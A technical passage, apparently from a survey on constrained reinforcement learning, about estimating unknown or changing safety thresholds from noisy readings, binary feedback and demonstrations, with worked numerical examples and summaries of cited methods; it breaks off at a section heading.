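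With 10 states, 4 actions, 10 steps, 10,000 episodes, one constraint and δ = 0.05, mSAHT/δ is 80 million and its logarithm is 18.2. For a margin below 1, N, the number of visits to one state-action pair at one step, must exceed 4 · 100 · 18.2, or about 7,280. An agent visits one pair per step in each episode, so over 10,000 episodes each of the 40 pairs gets an average of 250 visits at each step. At 250 visits the margin is 5.4. Until a pair has 73 visits, the margin stays at its cap of 10 and the estimate is uninformative.

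A shorter window makes this worse. With γ = 1/2, the window never holds more than 5,000 episodes, so the margin is at least 1.2 even for a pair that the agent visits in every episode. If the threshold were the same everywhere, the agent could pool its readings. Even counting only one independent reading per episode, it would then have a margin of 0.25 after 10,000 episodes, valid throughout the run.

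The figure of 7,280 visits is partly due to a loose constant. For one state-action pair at one step, a window is a run of consecutive visits, so there are at most about T²/2 ways to choose its start and end. A union bound over all these windows and all 400 combinations of state, action and step gives the same margin with about 1,370 visits, which is still more than five times the average number of visits.

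The errors also add up over an episode. The constraint depends on the sum of ten step thresholds, so if each has a margin of 1, the sum can be off by 10, which is the whole range of the safety score. The cause is again the assumption that a single step's threshold can be as large as H. If step thresholds lay between 0 and 1, the same 7,280 visits would give a margin of 0.1 per step and 1 per episode.

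### Percentiles for chance constraints

An agent that must meet a random threshold with 95 per cent probability needs the threshold's 95th percentile instead of its mean. The natural estimate is the value that 95 per cent of the n readings do not exceed. For safety, the agent can raise the percentile it takes from the readings by √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)), the margin given by the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality. With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of readings at or below any value is within this margin of the true probability, for all values at once. Hoeffding's inequality gives the same margin for the mean of scores between 0 and 1.

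After 10,000 readings the margin is 1.4 percentage points, so the agent uses the 96.4th percentile of its data. If the threshold is uniform between 3 and 7, that percentile is about 6.85, close to the correct 6.8. After 100 readings the margin is 13.6 points, and the agent would need the 108.6th percentile, which does not exist. This method gives an answer only after about 738 readings, when the margin drops to 5 points.

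A simpler argument works with fewer readings. All n readings fall at or below the 95th percentile with probability about 0.95ⁿ, which drops below 5 per cent at n = 59. The largest of 59 readings is therefore a safe working threshold with 95 per cent confidence. This method requires no assumption about the range of the readings, but it is cautious. For the uniform threshold, the largest reading averages 6.93.

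A percentile estimate is more accurate when more readings fall near the percentile. In the earlier example, the threshold is 4.8 in 95 per cent of episodes and 8.8 in the rest. Its 95th percentile is 4.8, but any higher percentile is 8.8. In roughly half of all samples, however large, more than 5 per cent of the readings are 8.8, and the estimated percentile is then 8.8. An agent that must be sure of using a high enough threshold has to use 8.8, which reduces its reward from 7.60 to 4.17. The mean of the same threshold is easy to estimate.

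The other difficulty is telling sensor noise from real variation in the threshold, and taking several readings per episode helps. The threshold is the same throughout an episode, so any disagreement among the ten readings comes from the sensor, and averaging them first removes most of it. For the poor sensor that spreads its readings of a fixed threshold of 5 between 3 and 7, averaging lowers the 95th percentile from 6.8 to about 5.6, and the reward wasted per episode from 1.54 to 0.51. The agent can also estimate the sensor's variance from the disagreement within episodes and subtract a tenth of it from the variance between episode averages. In this case, that leaves no variance to attribute to the threshold.

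### Does a growing window follow a moving threshold?

Zuo and He present their estimator as a way to handle thresholds that are "dynamically evolving over time". But the proof in the second version of their paper (a third followed on 24 December 2025) assumes that the readings for each state, action and step have the same mean in every episode. Under that assumption, dropping old readings has no benefit and widens the margin. The window holds a share γ of the episodes, so the margin is about 1/√γ times as wide as that of the full average, or about 1.41 times for γ = 1/2.

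Hoeffding's inequality doesn't require the readings to have equal means, so a modified form still holds when the mean moves. In that form, the average of the readings is close to the average of the thresholds within the window. But the agent needs the current threshold, which can differ from the average threshold by much more than the margin.

For example, suppose a single threshold is read once per episode, with γ = 1/2. The threshold is 5 for the first 1,000 episodes and 8 after that. In episode 1,500, the window covers the latest 750 episodes, 250 of which date from before the rise. The estimate is therefore about 7, which is 1.0 too low. The margin of error is 0.50, so even an agent that adds it to the estimate uses 7.5, which is still 0.5 below the true threshold.

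Its cautious threshold stays too low until about episode 1,730, and old readings remain in the window until episode 2,000. By then, the cautious agent's shortfalls total about 720, compared with about 1,160 for an agent that enforces the estimate without a margin. If the threshold falls by 3 instead of rising, the same errors make the agent too cautious, and it loses reward at a rate of 6/7 per unit.

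The delay grows with the age of the run. After a change in episode t₀, the window is clean only in episode t₀/(1 − γ), which is 2t₀ for γ = 1/2. Adding up the errors until then gives a total of approximately

Δ · t₀ · (ln(1/(1 − γ))/γ − 1)

for a change of size Δ. With γ = 1/2 this is 0.39 · Δ · t₀. A rise of 3 halfway through a run of T episodes therefore causes a total error of about 0.58T, and the estimate is wrong for the whole second half. Adding a margin does not prevent this, because the margins shrink and their sum grows only as √T. A single change is thus enough to break a √T bound on violations. The growing window does follow change in the sense that it eventually forgets, which the full average never does. But its memory lengthens all the time, so each change takes longer to work through than the one before.

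The same weakness appears when the threshold drifts steadily. If the threshold rises by 0.001 per episode, the average over a window lags behind it by 0.001 times half the window's length. For γ = 1/2, the lag grows from 0.25 in episode 1,000 to 2.5 in episode 10,000, while the agent's margin for error in its estimate shrinks from 0.61 to 0.19.

### Fixed windows and restarts

A fixed-length window keeps the memory from growing. The table compares four rules over 10,000 episodes, with one reading per episode. The total error adds up how far the estimate falls below the threshold in each episode after the threshold rises by 3, ignoring noise.

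| Readings used | Margin in episode 10,000 | Total error, rise after episode 1,000 | Total error, rise after episode 9,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.14 | 6,900 | 2,840 |
| Latest half (γ = 1/2) | 0.19 | 1,160 | 2,690 |
| Latest tenth (γ = 1/10) | 0.43 | 160 | 1,450 |
| Latest 200 | 0.96 | 300 | 300 |

The fixed window needs 200 episodes to recover from a change, no matter when the change occurs. But its margin stays at 0.96 even if the threshold doesn't move for the rest of the run.

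The best length balances these two errors. Let V be the total drift, the sum of the sizes of all changes over the run. With a window of W episodes, noise contributes at most about 13.6 · T/√W in total, using the 95 per cent margin for readings between 0 and 10. A change of size Δ contributes ΔW/2, so all changes together contribute VW/2. The sum is smallest when

W = (13.6 · T/V)^(2/3),

and at that length it is proportional to V^(1/3) · T^(2/3). For T = 10,000 and V = 3, the best window is about 1,270 episodes long and the total error is at most 5,700, or 0.57 per episode. The window of 200 in the table is too short for a threshold that changes only once: its total bound is 9,900.

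A drifting threshold is therefore harder for this method to learn than a fixed one. If the total drift stays the same, running 100 times as many episodes multiplies the bound on the total error by 22, whereas a √T bound would grow by a factor of 10. The error per episode still goes to zero. If the threshold keeps drifting at a constant rate, V grows in proportion to T, so the best window has a fixed length and the error per episode does not go to zero.

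The agent must know V in advance to choose W. If it expects a drift of 3 and the true drift is 30, its window of 1,270 episodes gives a bound of 22,900, compared with 12,300 for the right window of about 270. Ding and Lavaei (2022), in *Provably Efficient Primal-dual Reinforcement Learning For Cmdps With Non-stationary Objectives And Constraints*, extend this assumption to whole CMDPs. The rewards, safety scores and transition probabilities can change arbitrarily, provided that the total change in each stays within a budget the agent knows. They observe that an agent with no knowledge of how the CMDP will change can hardly guarantee small violations, if at all.

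Their setting also covers a drifting threshold if the agent subtracts the readings from the safety scores and works with the net scores. The moving threshold then becomes a moving safety score, and the same amount of drift counts toward the budget. For example, if the threshold rises by 3, the mean net score of each step falls by 0.3, which adds up to 3 over the ten steps.

Ding and Lavaei's algorithm periodically discards what it has learned and starts again, instead of using a sliding window. Restarts are simpler to analyse because each block between them is a fresh run of an algorithm for nearly constant conditions. They also reset the multiplier, which may have adapted to a threshold that no longer applies. For the threshold estimate alone, restarts follow the same T^(2/3) pattern with different constants. The agent needs to store only a running total and a count, whereas a sliding window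 requires all W readings. But the agent has very little data just after a restart. With ten readings, its margin is back at 4.3, and adding that to an estimate of 5 gives a threshold of 9.3, which no policy in the example can reach.

An agent can also keep all its data until the threshold appears to have moved. It compares the average of recent readings with the average of older ones and restarts if they differ by more than the sum of their margins. The margins must hold for every possible stretch of readings to keep the chance of a false alarm in 10,000 episodes to at most 5 per cent. After 1,000 episodes at the old level, the average then has a margin of 1.03. If the threshold rises by 3, the agent typically detects the change about 280 episodes later, when the margin of the recent average has shrunk to 1.97, the difference between 3 and 1.03. While the threshold stays the same, the agent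 keeps the narrow margin of the full average, which it can't do with fixed windows or scheduled restarts.

Detection suits rare, large jumps. A rise of 0.5 would go unnoticed for the whole run, because the margin for the old level alone is twice that. Each undetected change does little harm by itself, but in a slow drift many of them add up.

For a chance constraint, the agent can track a moving percentile without storing any readings. To follow the 95th percentile, it raises its estimate by 0.95η after each reading above it and lowers it by 0.05η after each reading at or below it, where η is the step size. The two movements balance when 5 per cent of the readings are above the estimate. With η = 0.1 and a threshold that is uniform between 3 and 7, the estimate settles near 6.8. If the range shifts up to between 6 and 10, the estimate comes within 0.3 of the new percentile after about 90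 episodes. If the range later shifts back, the estimate falls by only 0.005 per episode and takes about 540 episodes to get equally close. The rule therefore reacts quickly when conditions become stricter and slowly when they relax, which favours safety. With a constant step size the estimate never stops fluctuating, so the agent must trade speed against precision here too. Variants take larger steps when the latest reading is far from the estimate, so they recover faster from a large shift.

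### Thresholds set by an adversary

All these methods assume that the past is informative about the present. Without that assumption, an adversary who knows the agent's algorithm could pick each threshold to do the most damage. A guarantee against such an adversary holds for every possible sequence of thresholds, whether or not anyone chose them to do harm. There is no longer a true mean to estimate. The usual benchmark is the single policy that, in hindsight, earns the most among those whose safety is at least the average of all the thresholds the adversary set. We assume the agent sees each threshold exactly, without noise.

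In the ten-step example, such an adversary is harmless if the thresholds stay between 2 and 9 and the agent enforces the previous episode's threshold. The agent's total safety then differs from the total of the thresholds only because of the first and last episodes, so weak violation is never more than 7. Reward falls by exactly 6/7 per unit of safety in this range, so the regret is never more than 6. Neither total grows with T. The bound on violation holds only for weak violation, because if the thresholds alternate between 3 and 7, the agent is 4 short in every second episode.

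This fails when thresholds can fall below 2, where going fast all the time provides more safety than required. Suppose the threshold is 9 for the first half of the run. An agent that complies has to go slow all the time and earns 4 per episode. If the threshold then drops to 0, the average threshold over the run is 4.5, and a fixed policy with a safety of 4.5 would have earned 7.86 per episode. The agent can earn at most 10 per episode in the second half, so its average over the run is at most 7, which is 0.86 less than the fixed policy would have earned.

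The agent could have earned more reward by taking more fast steps at the start. But if the threshold then stays at 9, it can never make up the lost safety, because no policy scores above 9. During the first half, it cannot tell which of the two futures will follow. Its best compromise is an average safety of about 8.1 in that half, and even then either its regret or its weak violation reaches at least 0.46T in one of the two futures. Seeing each threshold before its episode does not help, because the agent still doesn't know the later ones. So no algorithm can guarantee that both totals grow more slowly than T for every sequence of thresholds.

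*Taming Adversarial Constraints in CMDPs* (Stradi et al., 2025) starts from the general form of this impossibility result. It gives algorithms whose guarantees weaken gradually as C, a measure of how adversarial the environment is, increases. In the worst case, C is proportional to T and the guarantees become vacuous, as the impossibility result requires. The first algorithm needs to know C. When C is unknown, a second algorithm achieves the same results by running several copies of the first and selecting among them to balance regret against violation.

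Averaging the readings shows why a gradual guarantee is possible. Let C be the sum, over all episodes, of the distance between the episode's threshold and a fixed reference value. After t readings, the adversary has moved the average away from the reference by at most C/t. Over T episodes, these errors add up to at most C · (1 + ln T), on top of the error from noise. The distance between each episode's threshold and the reference adds at most another C in total. The total error is therefore of order √T + C, up to a logarithmic factor, and computing the average doesn't require knowing C. This calculation covers only the threshold, whereas Stradi and co-authors address the harder problem of learning a whole CMDP.

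C can be small when the total drift V is large, and vice versa. Suppose that in a run of 10,000 episodes the threshold is 3 units higher in 100 isolated episodes. Then C is 300, and V is 600 because every spike goes up and comes down again. The plain average has a total error of at most about 6,100. The best fixed window for that much drift has a bound of about 33,000, or 3.3 per episode, which is close to useless. If the threshold instead rises permanently by 3 halfway through the run, V is only 3 and the window's bound is 5,700. But C is 15,000, because the distances from any fixed reference value add up to at least that, so a guarantee in terms of C is uninformative. An agent should keep its old data if it expects brief disturbances and discard it if it expects lasting changes, but the choice is hard when it can't tell which of the two has just begun.

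The impossibility result also depends on which policy the agent is compared with. If the comparison policy must meet every threshold, and not just their average, the agent can do well in the same example by enforcing the highest threshold it has seen so far. It then falls short only when the adversary sets a higher one, and only by the difference between the two. Even strong violation, measured against the thresholds actually set, therefore adds up to at most 7 over the whole run, because the agent's safety starts at 2 or more and no comparison policy exists if a threshold exceeds 9. The agent also never earns less than the comparison policy, which must meet the highest threshold of the whole run from the first episode.

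That guarantee is easy to meet because the comparison policy is so cautious. After a single threshold of 9, the agent goes slow for ever and earns 4 per episode, even if every later threshold is 0. Noise makes the rule even worse, because the highest of many noisy readings mostly reflects the largest sensor error.

One can also restrict the adversary to the losses, the counterpart of rewards. *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2025) studies this setting, in which the constraints remain random draws. In the example, an opponent would set the rewards for fast and slow steps each day, but the threshold readings would keep a fixed mean. The agent could then still average the readings and use the same Hoeffding margin as without an adversary.

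## Learning a threshold from violations, labels and demonstrations

The estimators described so far need readings of the threshold α, which are often unavailable. The agent may instead have alarms that go off when a policy falls short, a supervisor's labels of episodes as safe or unsafe, or demonstrations by people who already respect the threshold. Such evidence gives bounds on α. If a policy with safety 6 passes, α is at most 6, and if it fails, α is above 6.

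### Yes-or-no signals

Suppose α is fixed somewhere between 0 and 10, a safety level of 10 is certain to be enough, and the agent can test any level in between. The fastest method is to halve the interval repeatedly, testing 5 first and then 2.5 or 7.5 depending on the result. After seven trials the interval is less than 0.1 wide. But if α is close to 10, all seven trials violate the constraint, and the first falls short by nearly 5.

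The agent can also start at 10 and move down in steps of 0.1 until a trial fails. This takes up to 99 trials but causes at most one violation, with a shortfall of at most 0.1.

Between these extremes, the agent can decide in advance how many violations it will accept. If it accepts at most v violations in n trials, there are 1 + n + C(n,2) + … + C(n,v) possible records of which trials had violations, where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k trials out of n. The agent needs at least 100 possible records to tell which of 100 intervals of width 0.1 contains the threshold.

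| Violations accepted | Trials needed in the worst case |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99 |
| 2 | 14 |
| 3 | 9 |
| 4 | 8 |
| 5 or more | 7 |

Accepting a second violation saves 85 trials. The agent first descends in large steps that shrink by 0.1 each time (1.4, 1.3, 1.2, ...), and after the first failure it searches the last of these steps in increments of 0.1. Because the initial steps are large, the first violation can be as deep as 1.4. An agent that accepts no violations cannot locate α, because its successes show only that α is no higher than the lowest level it has tried.

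In the ten-step example, policies can reach safety levels from 2 to 9. If α is 5, repeatedly halving this range takes seven trials, four of which are violations with a total shortfall of 1.8. Lowering the level gradually from 9 takes 41 trials and causes only one violation, of 0.1, but the agent loses about 67 units of reward by being too cautious.

### Noisy signals and random thresholds

If each signal is wrong with probability 20 per cent, the agent has to repeat each test and take the majority result. By Hoeffding's inequality, 28 repetitions per test are enough to get all seven halvings right with 95 per cent probability, for a total of 196 trials. A creeping agent that stopped at the first alarm would stop after about five trials on average, whatever the threshold. To be as reliable as halving, it must repeat each test 43 times, so it may need over 4,000 trials, and it tries the first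 unsafe level 43 times instead of once.

Assuming a constant error rate is also optimistic. *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities* (2023) notes that comparisons often become harder near the point being sought. It studies the task of finding, in a row of coins whose unknown probabilities of heads increase from left to right, the coin at which the probability crosses a target τ. With plain repetition, the number of flips grows as τ(1 − τ)/ε², where ε is the tolerated error in the probability, so halving ε takes four times as many flips.

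Coin flips describe a random threshold well. If the threshold α̃ is uniform between 3 and 7, a policy with safety v in that range fails with probability (7 − v)/4. A search for the level with a 5 per cent failure rate therefore leads to 6.8, which is the level the chance constraint requires. As with direct readings, 59 passes in a row are enough for 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 5 per cent.

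The mean threshold is harder to learn this way, because the level at which half the trials fail is the median. For the threshold that is 4.8 in 95 per cent of episodes and 8.8 in the rest, the median is 4.8 and the mean is 5. The agent can still learn the mean by testing levels drawn uniformly between 2 and 9, recording 2 after a pass and 9 after a failure. A threshold of α̃ causes a failure with probability (α̃ − 2)/7, so the recorded number equals α̃ on average, and the agent can average these numbers as it would threshold readings. Estimating the mean to within a margin of 0.1 takes about 10,000 trials. When the mean is 5, three in seven of them fail, which gives about 4,300 violations.

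### Labels from people

The agent doesn't need to violate the threshold if an expert can tell it whether an action would do so. In *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback*, Bennett, Misra and Kallus (2022) let the agent question an expert between episodes. It can ask about any action in a state it has visited, including actions it has never taken, and the expert answers "safe" or "unsafe".

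The SABRE algorithm starts with a policy known to be safe and a set of candidate safety rules, one of which must be correct. The agent asks whether specific actions are safe, and each answer eliminates the rules that contradict it. An action is certainly safe if all remaining rules allow it. SABRE rewards the agent for reaching states where the remaining rules disagree, but lets it use only policies that all of them consider safe. The agent then asks about the disputed actions in those states.

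SABRE is certain never to take an unsafe action, provided the correct rule is among the candidates. Bennett and colleagues call this condition a major limitation. The number of questions grows as log(1/ε), where ε is the tolerated loss of reward, while the number of episodes grows at least as 1/ε. In a small test with four actions and five-step episodes, SABRE earned a near-optimal reward within 7,000 episodes and took no unsafe actions. It asked the expert about only 0.2 per cent of the state-action pairs it encountered. A standard algorithm that ignored safety earned about as much but took many unsafe actions. If the candidate rules differed only in α and the expert could judge whole policies, seven questions would locate α within 0.1 without any violation.

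Without an expert, the agent gets labels only for actions it takes. To learn from these labels, Wachi, Hashimoto and Hashimoto (2024), in *Long-Term Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback*, assume a generalized linear model, in which the probability of a "safe" label depends on a weighted sum of known features. Their algorithm considers the states that actions lead to and takes only actions that are safe according to the model. It guarantees, with high probability, that every action in an episode is safe.

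Judging a whole episode often takes people less effort than judging each step, but the label doesn't show which step was unsafe. Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, treat the episode's label as a noisy label for each state in it and train an ordinary classifier. They report performance close to that of an agent that knows the cost function. *TraCeS* (2025) trains a model of the probability that an episode has not yet violated the constraint. The model writes this probability as a product with one factor per step, so a small factor identifies a step as a main contributor to a violation. This method needs neither a hand-designed cost function nor a known threshold.

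An agent that learns the safety score and the threshold together from labels cannot fully determine either. Doubling every score and the threshold leaves all labels unchanged, so the agent can identify only the boundary between safe and unsafe behaviour. Even when the scores are known, labels may only narrow the threshold to a range. In the ten-step example, five fast steps score 5.5 and six score 4.8, so all thresholds above 4.8 and up to 5.5 give the same labels, no matter how many episodes people judge. An agent that assumes a threshold of 5.5 as a precaution may lose up to 0.6 of reward per episode.

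Some robots receive a measurement when they succeed, but after a crash they learn only that it happened. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) describes two simple remedies, recording a fixed penalty for every crash or using the data from before it. *Robot Learning with Crash Constraints* (2020) instead combines successes and failures in one statistical model, which also estimates the unknown threshold. The researchers tested it on a real four-legged jumping robot. The method is meant for failures that are undesirable but not catastrophic, because the robot must sometimes crash to learn the threshold.

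### When crossing the threshold ends the run

If the first violation ends the run, the agent can't use what it has learned from it. Johari and Schmit (2018), in *Learning with Abandonment*, study a platform that sends emails to a subscriber, who unsubscribes permanently if she gets too many. Converted to the convention used here, the platform chooses a safety level v in each period, where a higher v means fewer emails, and earns a reward r(v) that falls as v rises. The subscriber leaves the first time v is below her hidden threshold α, and the platform earns nothing in that period or afterwards. The platform knows the distribution of α but not her particular value, and it discounts future rewards by a factor γ per period.

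One might expect the platform to start cautiously and take slightly more risk after each success. Johari and Schmit prove that it should instead choose one level and keep it, namely the v that maximizes

r(v) · P(α ≤ v).

To see why, suppose the best plan used a level y and then a riskier level z. A user whose threshold α is above y would leave immediately at either level, so the platform can make its first choice as if it already knew that α ≤ y. It knows the same thing after the first period if the user stays. If z is the best choice then, it was also the best choice at the start.

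If α is uniform between 0 and 1 and the reward is 1 − v, the best level is 1/2. Half of all users leave immediately, and the platform never finds out how much more the others would have tolerated. The discount factor makes no difference, because a user who stays after the first period never leaves. If the threshold is redrawn in every period, a constant level is still best, but users can leave in any period. With γ = 0.9, the best level rises to 0.76.

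In the ten-step example, suppose the threshold is drawn once, uniformly between 3 and 7, and any violation ends the run without reward. The best safety level is 7, so the agent takes no risk. Lowering the safety level to 6 would earn 6/7 more per episode if the agent survived, but would carry a one-in-four risk of losing everything. When the agent stands to lose more from a violation than it can gain by risking one, the optimal policy never tests the threshold. In other cases, such as the email example, the optimal policy can risk a violation, because Johari and Schmit maximize expected reward and do not forbid violations.

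A platform can still learn from one user to the next. Johari and Schmit's algorithm divides the range of possible levels into a grid and assigns each new user one level, favouring levels that have done well or have been assigned to few users. Under their assumptions on the reward and the distribution of thresholds, the regret over n users is of order √(n log n). No algorithm that keeps a constant level for each user can do better than order √n in the worst case. In simulations with 2,000 users, the lowest regret came from a simpler strategy, which learned the exact thresholds of the first 110 users and then used the best constant level for the rest. The platform loses each user whose threshold it learns exactly, because it must raise the level until she leaves. This strategy also had the advantage of being given the reward function.

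When users sometimes forgive a violation, testing their limits is worthwhile. The optimal plan resembles binary search at first, but it stops before finding the threshold and settles at the safe end of the remaining interval. It stops early even if users never leave, because each failed test loses a period's reward, and a more precise estimate eventually gains less than that.

### Exploring outward from a safe start

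When no violation is acceptable, the agent has to recognize unsafe states before it enters them. *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Wachi and Sui, 2020) considers a Mars rover on unknown terrain. A state s is safe if its safety score g(s) is at least a known threshold h. The rover doesn't know g but can take noisy measurements of it in the states it visits.

Their algorithm, SNO-MDP, assumes that the rover starts in a set of states known to be safe and that g changes smoothly. Between two states a distance d apart, the score can change by at most L · d, where L is a known constant. The algorithm also models g as a Gaussian process, a statistical model that turns measurements into confidence intervals for states the rover has not yet visited. If l(s) is the lower end of the interval for a certified state s, then another state s′ satisfies the safety constraint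 with high probability if

l(s) − L · d(s, s′) ≥ h.

For example, suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the score changes by at most 0.1 per metre. If a state has a score of at least 0.8, everything within 3 metres of it is safe. If the rover drives to the edge of this area and measures a score of at least 0.7 there, it can certify another 2 metres. Before entering a state, it checks that it can get back to the area it has already certified.

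A yes-or-no signal would not allow this, because it shows only that the score is at least h, which certifies no distance. Bennett and colleagues illustrate the difference with a linear safety rule. The agent can extrapolate from noisy scores to almost all unseen states, but even with error-free labels it remains unsure about everything between the safe and unsafe examples.

SNO-MDP works in two stages. In the first, the rover considers the certified states whose measurement could enlarge the safe area and visits those where the score is most uncertain. In the second, it maximizes reward within the safe area. Wachi and Sui prove that, with high probability, every state the rover visits is safe and the certified area eventually includes everything the rover can safely learn about from its starting point, within a chosen error tolerance. The number of steps this takes grows with the size of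 the area and the inverse square of the tolerance. Because full exploration is slow, a variant moves to the second stage once it finds that a larger safe area could not improve the reward.

In a simulation with real Mars elevation data, slopes above 25 degrees counted as unsafe. SNO-MDP earned 49 per cent of the reward of an agent that knew the terrain, and 78 per cent with early stopping. A version with a less strict stopping rule, which has no guarantee of near-optimal reward, earned 81 per cent. Two earlier safe-exploration methods earned 34 and 59 per cent. None of the methods took an unsafe action, so the results distinguish them only by reward. Wachi and Sui set the width of the confidence intervals by hand instead of using the formula from their theorem, so the theorem does not guarantee the absence of unsafe actions in this experiment.

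The rover learns which states are safe only where it can drive without crossing unsafe ground, so a safe plateau behind a steep slope remains unexplored. It also cannot learn the threshold h, because measuring slopes does not reveal the angle at which it would tip over. But if it can measure a local threshold along with the score, it can explore using the difference between them, the net score, as long as that also changes smoothly.

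### What safe demonstrations prove

People who already respect a threshold can show the agent what is allowed. If an experienced driver in the ten-step example averages a safety of 6, then α is at most 6, and every policy with a safety of 6 or more is allowed. Safe demonstrations, like the data from an agent that avoids all violations, give no lower limit on α, because a driver with a threshold of 2 might also choose 6.

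This argument requires the agent to know the safety scores. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) assumes that the agent doesn't know the scores, the thresholds or what each demonstrator wanted to achieve. Its algorithm, CoCoRL, relies on the fact that choosing at random between two safe policies is also safe. CoCoRL therefore treats every mixture of the demonstrated policies as safe. It describes each mixture by how much of each relevant feature the mixture accumulates on average, converts the boundary of the resulting set into linear constraints, and passes these to a standard algorithm for known thresholds.

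Without further assumptions, no set larger than the set of mixtures is certain to be safe. For any policy outside the set of mixtures, there are constraints that forbid it and rewards that make all the demonstrations optimal. In the ten-step example, if one driver always goes slow and another goes fast on 3/7 of the steps, CoCoRL allows any share of fast steps between 0 and 3/7, although 4/7 would be safe.

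This gap closes if demonstrators have varied goals and pursue them optimally. Under linear rewards, an optimal demonstrator can be found at a corner of the safe set, so the agent eventually sees every corner that matters. Lindner and colleagues bound how many demonstrations this takes. In the ten-step example, the safe set has only two corners, going slow all the time and going fast on 4/7 of the steps. By their bound, 146 demonstrations are enough for a 95 per cent probability that the agent loses no reward on a new task. But the number of corners can grow rapidly with the number of features, and for 100,000 corners the bound requires about 29 million demonstrations.

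An alternative is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour and could represent the constraint as a penalty that acts like a multiplier. In the ten-step example, even the correct multiplier of 6/7 does not rule out unsafe mixtures, and it is correct for only one task. If the reward for a slow step later drops from 0.4 to 0.1, the correct multiplier becomes 9/7, and an agent that still uses 6/7 will go fast on every step, with a safety of 2.

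Lindner and colleagues observed such failures in simulations. In grid worlds that limited visits to certain cells, CoCoRL always found safe policies over 100 runs, while none of the methods based on inverse reinforcement learning did. Copying the best demonstrated policy worked equally well at first, but became unsafe when the researchers changed how the environment responded to actions. In a simulated road intersection, CoCoRL remained safe and earned high rewards after about 200 demonstrations. With fewer demonstrations, the optimizer sometimes found no permitted policy, and the car stopped before the intersection.

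### Inferring limits from what the demonstrator avoids

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning learns more from each demonstration by assuming that the demonstrator earns as much reward as the constraint permits. Suppose the agent in the ten-step example knows a driver's rewards, and the driver earns more by going fast. If the driver goes fast on only 4/7 of the steps, the constraint must be preventing more, so α must be 5. A driver who earns more by going slow reveals nothing about α, because the constraint doesn't limit that driver's choices.

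The inferred threshold is accurate only if the assumption holds. If a driver is more cautious than necessary and averages 5.5, the agent infers a threshold of 5.5, which reduces reward but remains safe. If the driver breaks the rule and averages 4.5, the agent infers 4.5. It can learn from such demonstrations without committing violations itself, but its policy may then be unsafe in every episode.

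Learning a threshold from demonstrations is harder when the demonstrator's reward is also uncertain. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives an example with two actions, one of which the demonstrator may take at most 3/4 of the time. Once the demonstrator reaches that limit, raising the reward for this action no longer changes their behaviour, so the data cannot determine the reward. If people also randomize out of habit, the constraint becomes uncertain too. A driver who goes fast on 4/7 of the steps may be obeying a threshold of 5 or may just slightly prefer going fast.

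Even with a known reward, many constraints can explain the same behaviour. *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) therefore aims to recover the whole set of cost functions consistent with the expert's choices. Many other methods select only the smallest constraint that explains the data. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) trains a classifier to separate the expert's states from those of a learned policy. It lets the user choose the cost threshold, which has no independent meaning because the algorithm learns the cost.

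The learned constraint can also differ from the rule the expert had in mind. A driver avoids crashes and also states in which a crash is inevitable, such as approaching a wall too fast to stop. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) shows that inverse constraint learning recovers this larger set, which depends on both the vehicle and the rule. A safe distance inferred from a car with good brakes may therefore be too short for a truck. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) presents SafeQIL, an algorithm that learns to assess how safe states are, including states that no demonstration visited. It uses these assessments to choose actions and does not try to recover the constraint.

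Many of these methods need more than safe examples. Some explore the environment during training and may violate the constraint they are trying to learn, while others use recordings of possibly unsafe behaviour. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) replaces such data with imagined alternatives. Its method, CF-KKT, learns how the system moves from the demonstrations, then searches near each one for behaviour that would have earned more reward. Because the expert did not choose that behaviour, the method treats it as evidence of a constraint. In the ten-step example, going fast on 5/7 of the steps would earn 8.29 instead of 7.43, so the agent would conclude that a safety of 4 is too low.

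In simulated robot-control tasks, Zhang and colleagues report that their method, using less data and no unsafe examples, learned safer policies than earlier methods that learn from fixed datasets. But a rejected alternative path shows only that at least one point on it was forbidden, not which one, as *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (2018) had already noted. The imagined alternatives must also be physically possible. If the learned model wrongly predicts that a robot could take a shortcut, the agent may mistake the robot's physical limits for a safety rule.

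## What not knowing the threshold costs in reward and violations

An agent that learns the threshold α from readings, alarms or demonstrations will enforce a working threshold that is somewhat too high or too low. To isolate the effect of this error, suppose first that the agent knows everything else (the transitions, rewards and safety scores).

### The price of a fixed error

In the ten-step example with α = 5, the best reward is 7.43. If the agent enforces 5.5 instead, it earns 7.00, a loss of 0.43. If it enforces 4.5, it earns 7.86, but its safety is 0.5 too low. An agent whose threshold is too strict by ε therefore loses λε of reward, where λ = 6/7 is the multiplier. If the threshold is too loose by ε, the agent's safety is ε too low and it gains λε of reward, which appears as negative regret.

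Negative regret can hide poor decisions. Tercan and Ozay avoid this by comparing a policy that falls short by δ with the best policy for the threshold α − δ. The agent that enforces a threshold of 4.5 falls short by 0.5, and its regret by this measure is zero because no policy with that shortfall earns more.

In a larger CMDP, λε is only a lower limit on the reward lost to strictness, because the loss per unit can grow as the threshold rises. The Slater condition gives an upper limit. Suppose a strictly safe policy exceeds α by a margin ξ. If the agent follows this policy in a share ε/ξ of episodes and the best policy in the rest, its average safety is at least α + ε. It gives up the same share of the difference in reward between the two policies, so it loses at most ρε, where the Slater ratio ρ is that difference divided by ξ. In the example, ρ and λ are both 6/7, so the limits coincide.

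In *Multi-Armed Bandits with Minimum Aggregated Revenue Constraints*, Ben Yahmed, El Ferchichi and colleagues (2025) study a platform that must earn each of its content providers a minimum revenue. Their sensitivity coefficient is the fastest rate at which reward falls as all the minimums rise together, up to the highest level that any policy can meet. They prove that it is finite if some policy exceeds every minimum and the linear programme is non-degenerate.

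### The cost over a whole run

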